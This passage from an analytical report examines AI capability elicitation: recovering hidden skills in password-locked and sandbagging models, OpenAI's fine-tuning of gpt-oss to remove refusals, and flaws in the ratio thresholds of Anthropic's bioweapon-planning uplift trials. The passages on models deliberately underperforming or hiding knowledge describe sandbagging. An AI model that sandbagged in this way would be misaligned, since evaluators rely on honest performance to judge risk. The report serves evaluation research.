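Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on password-locked models but worse on circuit-broken ones, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which kind of model is tested. The weak fine-tuning result for the password lock seems to conflict with the nearly full recovery in the other two studies. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference, since Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions in particular.

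Niyigaba and colleagues also told ordinary models to answer incorrectly and then tried to undo the instruction. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% on MMLU but lowered Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. On a science test with mostly four options per question, Mistral-24B fell from 16.5% to 6.4%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so a score of 6.4% means the model usually recognised the correct answer and avoided it. Although the gain was negative, the lower score is clearer evidence of hidden knowledge than the baseline.

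### When training goes past the known top

The score a model reaches with its password is a true ceiling only for the ability the researchers hid. Fine-tuning can push the score higher by also fixing unrelated weaknesses or teaching the model something new. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team built five models, some of them sandbagging, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles. The password raised its score on them by 13 points. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised it by about 35 points, recovering around 270% of the gap between its scores with and without the password.

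The researchers kept whichever stage of training improved the test score most, which would inflate the result somewhat, but chance is unlikely to account for 22 extra points. The demonstration must have helped Oak in ways unrelated to the lock. An evaluator without the password would have concluded that Oak was hiding nearly three times as much ability as it was.

Harmless models also improved, with one gaining 10 points on a set of science questions after training on a single demonstration and another gaining 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Under the rules of the contest, a model could count as a sandbagger if its password added as little as 10 points, so a gain of that size couldn't distinguish a model that was hiding a skill from one that had lacked a good example. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the models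 could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

Nobody has a password score for an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues treat a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They point out that failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that none exists, so prompting can't establish the maximum.

Fine-tuning doesn't provide a maximum either, because the score depends partly on the demonstrations. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that if the demonstrations contain richer information than the original training data, the model may learn behaviour that it would rarely or never have produced. If they contain no examples of the target behaviour, fine-tuning on them gives the model no way to discover it.

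Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than models that hide skills for other reasons. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data as models locked after training to reach the same level.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the problem of the unknown maximum in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, imitating a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars.

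On one set of biology questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, and after fine-tuning it scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. The relative gain is undefined, and the absolute gain combines willingness to answer with knowledge of biology. Wallace and colleagues also trained a version only to stop refusing, which is the better baseline for measuring added knowledge. The released model is the right baseline for measuring what its safety training had held back. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser.

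Neither change helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and browsing rarely produced anything useful. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than 4 points. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints, so those scores can't show whether one model was more capable than another.

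OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for these tests but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so the results can't rank the four models by what an attacker could achieve. The results do help with OpenAI's own question, which was whether gpt-oss would add much to the dangers of models already available, because the extra work favoured gpt-oss and its lead in biology was still small. On four outside tests, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. One of those tests had 101 questions, so a single score on it has a standard error of up to 5 points.

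OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's High level in either field. They could reach this conclusion from the elicited scores without calculating a gain, but it depends on the team having found nearly the best that an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds, larger training sets or further pretraining might have raised the scores.

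### Are elicitation gains shrinking?

Solved examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning once produced large improvements, but they lower the scores of some later reasoning models. A ceiling can't explain these losses, but the models' built-in reasoning might, because extra instructions can interfere with it.

The evidence doesn't extend to elicitation in general. Scores near the top of MedQA can't show whether Medprompt's benefit really declined. The scaffold study compared a weaker and a stronger model from different companies, so it can't show a trend over time. Its average gain of 27 points for GPT-5.4-mini also shows that a recent small model can still score far below what it would with a good scaffold, even after allowing for the questions that code answered. o1-preview's improvement with extra reasoning is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's later finding that newer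 models make better use of large token budgets.

None of the fine-tuning studies followed one method through several generations of models. Their results varied with the demonstrations and with what had been limiting the score. In gpt-oss, removing refusals produced a large gain in biology, while further cybersecurity training produced almost none in a model already trained extensively as an agent. An evaluator could reasonably stop asking a reasoning model to think step by step, but these results don't justify omitting fine-tuning or the removal of refusals when testing a new model for dangerous capabilities.

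A direct test of the trend would apply the same techniques, with equal effort, to several generations of one developer's models, using questions that the newest model still often fails and the oldest sometimes solves. It would also include versions of each model that hide a skill unless given a password, and whose scores with the password are known. The researchers could then see whether a smaller gain meant that there was less hidden skill or that their techniques had recovered less of it.

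## Ratio thresholds in human uplift trials

The studies described so far tested models on their own. In human uplift trials, developers have sometimes used the ratio between the scores of people with and without a model to inform a safety decision. Anthropic did this in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its control group scored so well that the trial could not have produced a ratio as high as one of its thresholds.

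### The bioweapons planning trial

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Each of the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards, with access to its reasoning mode and research tools. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the main steps.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Points above control | Normalised gain |
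|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 | 51% |

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a total uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5× or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. Anthropic applied similar thresholds to the trial.

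Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below the 2.8× threshold. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with the same level of protection as its predecessor. It considered Opus 4 too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, so it released that model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

### Why 5× was out of reach

If the control group scores 25%, full marks for everyone in the assisted group would give a ratio of 100 ÷ 25 = 4. A model that led every participant to a perfect plan would therefore have landed between the two thresholds. The limit depends entirely on the control group:

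| Control score | Largest possible ratio | Assisted score needed for 2.8× | Assisted score needed for 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | Impossible |
| 35% | 2.9 | 98% | Impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

Once the control group scores above about 36%, even a 2.8× gain is impossible, so every model would count as acceptable. Control groups can score higher because an evaluator recruits more knowledgeable people, gives them more time or lets them use a better search engine. Anthropic says it measures success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, but a control group using a later version of the internet may do better.

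The alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, has two possible meanings. If it means a difference of 80 points between the groups, it was also unreachable, because the assisted group would have needed to score 105%. If it means an assisted score of 80%, the Opus 4 group was only 17 points short. On that reading, any assisted score of 80% or more, a ratio of at least 3.2, would have indicated significant risk under the raw criterion but not under the ratio criterion.

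A fivefold increase makes more sense for the real-world risk in Anthropic's threat analysis. If an attacker's chance of success is 1%, a model could raise it to 5%, which is still far below 100%. A similar number doesn't work on a rubric where people without the model already earned a quarter of the marks, because a perfect score is only four times theirs. The word "total" may also matter. If it refers to the whole path to a weapon and planning is one independent step, a ratio of 2.53 for planning would need only another factor of 2 from the remaining steps to reach 5.

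The ratio also depends on how many easy marks the rubric contains. Suppose 10 of every 100 marks were for facts that everyone in both groups got right. Without those marks, the control group would have scored 15 out of 90 (17%) and the Opus 4 group 53 out of 90 (59%). The ratio would have been 3.5, well above the 2.8 line, even though the plans were the same. Normalised gain would have stayed at 51%. Deloitte did change its rubric between trials, and Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the updated version.

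### How precise the ratio was

Anthropic doesn't define the ± figures, and the precision of the ratio depends on what they mean. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately:

√((control standard error ÷ control score)² + (assisted standard error ÷ assisted score)²)

With nine people in each group, the approximate 95% intervals for Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 are:

| If the ± is | Interval |
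|---|---|
| The standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| A 95% margin of error for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| The standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three ranges include 2.8. Even on the first reading, a model with a true ratio of 2.8 would produce a result of 2.53 or lower about three times in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that a model like Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold would require more than 80 people in each group, assuming the same averages and spread.

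Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group. If both averages have the same standard error in points, the control group accounts for 86% of the variance in the ratio's logarithm, because an error of 4 points is a much larger share of 25 than of 63. Had the control group scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have been exactly at the 2.8 threshold. A trial that will report a ratio should therefore have more people in the control group than in the assisted group. With scores like these and equal spread, the best split is about five people in the control group for every two in the assisted group, whereas equal groups are best for measuring a difference in points.

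### How much the flaw mattered

The unreachable threshold did little to undermine the May 2025 decision. Anthropic was mainly trying to show that its models were safe enough, and the threshold for that, 2.8×, was reachable. It then treated a result below 2.8× as inconclusive, which the intervals above support. It also had other evidence, including experts' finding that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

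Anthropic described written trials as much weaker proxies for a real attack, which also requires practical skill, materials and persistence. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% did not mean that the plan was 63% of the way to working. Anthropic said it used similar thresholds anyway to be conservative, meaning that it would treat a fivefold improvement on paper as a fivefold improvement in practice. That reasoning supports the 2.8× threshold but not the 5× threshold, which adds no caution because no result can reach it.

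Whether a model crosses a threshold of 5 depends on the unit. The odds ratio between Opus 4's score and the control score is 5.1, so Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold for significant risk if that threshold had been an odds ratio of 5. There was no particular reason to use odds, though, because a rubric score is a share of marks and not a chance of success.

### From ratios to critical failures

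For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic used a different trial to test for a higher level of danger. PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make, and Deloitte's rubric included 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic named two warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

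Dividing each assisted score by the published ratio gives the control scores in this table:

| Model | Control | Assisted | Ratio | Largest possible ratio | Gain in points | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 3.3 | 10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.27 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 3.7 | 22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 2.9 | 33 | 5.8 |

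This time the ratio threshold was reachable, and Opus 4.5 missed it by about one percentage point. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group's average score was higher. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, because dividing Opus 4.5's score by the earlier control score would have given a ratio of 2.4 and attributed the effect of the extra days to the model. But a higher control score also lowers the largest possible ratio. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the gain in points grew by nearly half, while the ratio rose by only 8%.

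Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher danger threshold, though it found the case less clear than it would have liked. It called its warning signs very conservative, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless, and said it might revise them.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it no longer set a threshold for the ratio. Instead, it would consider a result notable if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have counted as a warning sign under the November rule. By then Anthropic was using the virus trial to assess help with known weapons and relying on other exercises to assess the more advanced threat.

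A good argument supports the stricter number. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 failures per protocol would mean that about 0.6% of protocols contained none, while an average of 1.8 would mean about 15%. These percentages are only a guide, because real failures probably cluster: a person who misunderstands one step is likely to get related steps wrong. Still, the difference is a reason for evaluators to also publish the number of protocols without any critical failure. In the Mythos Preview trial, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two critical failures.

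Counting failures in the assisted group avoids dividing by the control score, but it measures how good the protocols are and can't by itself show how much the model contributed. That still requires a control group, and the one in this trial had only six people. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card's risk evaluations, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone with tools. The ratio between them is 2.5, and the highest possible ratio is 3.7.

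Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures across five runs, slightly fewer than people using it. Its protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those from the assisted group. On written tasks like this one, human participants may now add little, so cheaper automated runs could replace some of them. Laboratory studies would still need participants, because a person has to carry out the instructions.

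### Expert ratings and estimates of time saved

Anthropic's other human exercises for Mythos Preview relied on expert judgement. In one, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Even one credible plan that the model had substantially improved would have counted as notable, but graders found none. In another, experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

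The median was also 2 among biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the system card that Anthropic published in September 2026. Such ratings have a ceiling, but a more immediate limitation is that the steps are wide, so a panel's median can stay at 2 while the model improves considerably. Ratios between ratings aren't meaningful either, since a 4 doesn't mean twice as much help as a 2. Individual experts also disagreed, with two chemists considering Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0.

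For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also compared teams with different levels of expertise. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic inferred that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. Testing that inference would require more than five teams, including some without the model, because the two kinds of biologist might have scored similarly without it.

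Seven of the nine participants believed they could not have completed the task without the model. Mowshowitz quotes similar answers from the November 2026 trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 27 of 32 participants thought their task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Taken literally, these answers imply an infinite ratio, but they are guesses, because the participants never tried the tasks without the model.

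The graders' estimate of 15 working days without the model is a guess of the same kind. If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed. This ratio has no fixed maximum, but nobody measured the time without the model. Timing a few unassisted teams until they finish would show whether graders' estimates are roughly right.

In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to run larger human trials and develop new tests with third parties. Larger trials would help most with the control group's result, which is the weakest part of the ratio.

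### When almost everyone fails

In trials of practical work, by contrast, the control group can score so close to zero that the ratio depends on a handful of people. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic material.

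| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.2 to 2.8 | 15 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.24 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.8 |

The first row corresponds to 4 successes among 77 people with models and 5 among 76 without. Two more successes in the group with models would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, turning apparent harm into apparent help. The data are compatible with the models making success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. The interval is much easier to interpret in percentage points. The models probably changed the completion rate by no more than about 9 points in either direction.

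The cell-growing task gives a more precise ratio because many people in both groups succeeded. But with a control success rate of 55%, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8, so no model could have reached even Anthropic's 2.8× threshold. For the trial's other outcome, a model could have reached a ratio threshold, but the ratio would have been almost impossible to measure.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Counts of the intermediate steps people completed also suggested that those with models tended to get further. Partial credit reduces the floor effect, as it does for AI agents, but progress through early steps doesn't guarantee that more people would eventually finish.

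### Setting a threshold that a trial can reach

Official guidance on these trials is still at an early stage. In November 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, opened a consultation on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the first public draft of its Special Publication 2400-801. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) Comments are due by 22 February.

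*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adopts a social science framework for checking whether a difference is statistically sound, whether the treatment caused it, whether the score measures the intended quality, and whether the result applies elsewhere. It adds a principle on transparency, repeatability and verification. A trial could do well on all of these and still have an unreachable threshold, so the people setting the threshold need to check separately that it can be reached.

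*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies. The solutions it describes include shared task libraries and tracking versions of the evaluation infrastructure. Both would help with comparisons like the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, where the time limit changed along with the model.

The check takes a few minutes. Before the trial, the evaluator lists plausible control scores, perhaps from a small pilot, and calculates the assisted score needed to cross each threshold. If the control group might score anywhere from 20% to 35%, a threshold of 2.8× could mean an assisted score anywhere from 56% to 98%, and few experts would consider plans of such different quality equally dangerous.

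A threshold is usually clearer if it combines a specific dangerous score with a minimum difference from the control group. For example, a developer might require stricter safeguards if the assisted group averages at least 75% and scores at least 20 points above the control group. The first condition concerns the quality of the plans, and the second whether the model improved them. The assisted group can meet both conditions as long as the control group averages no more than 80%.

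The developer must also decide how to treat uncertainty. It could require the whole 95% interval for the assisted score to lie below 75% before ruling out the danger under this rule. If the ± in the May 2025 trial is the standard deviation between participants, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4 would be about 73%, and the model would pass. If the ± is a 95% margin of error, the upper end would be 76%, and Anthropic still could not have ruled out the danger.
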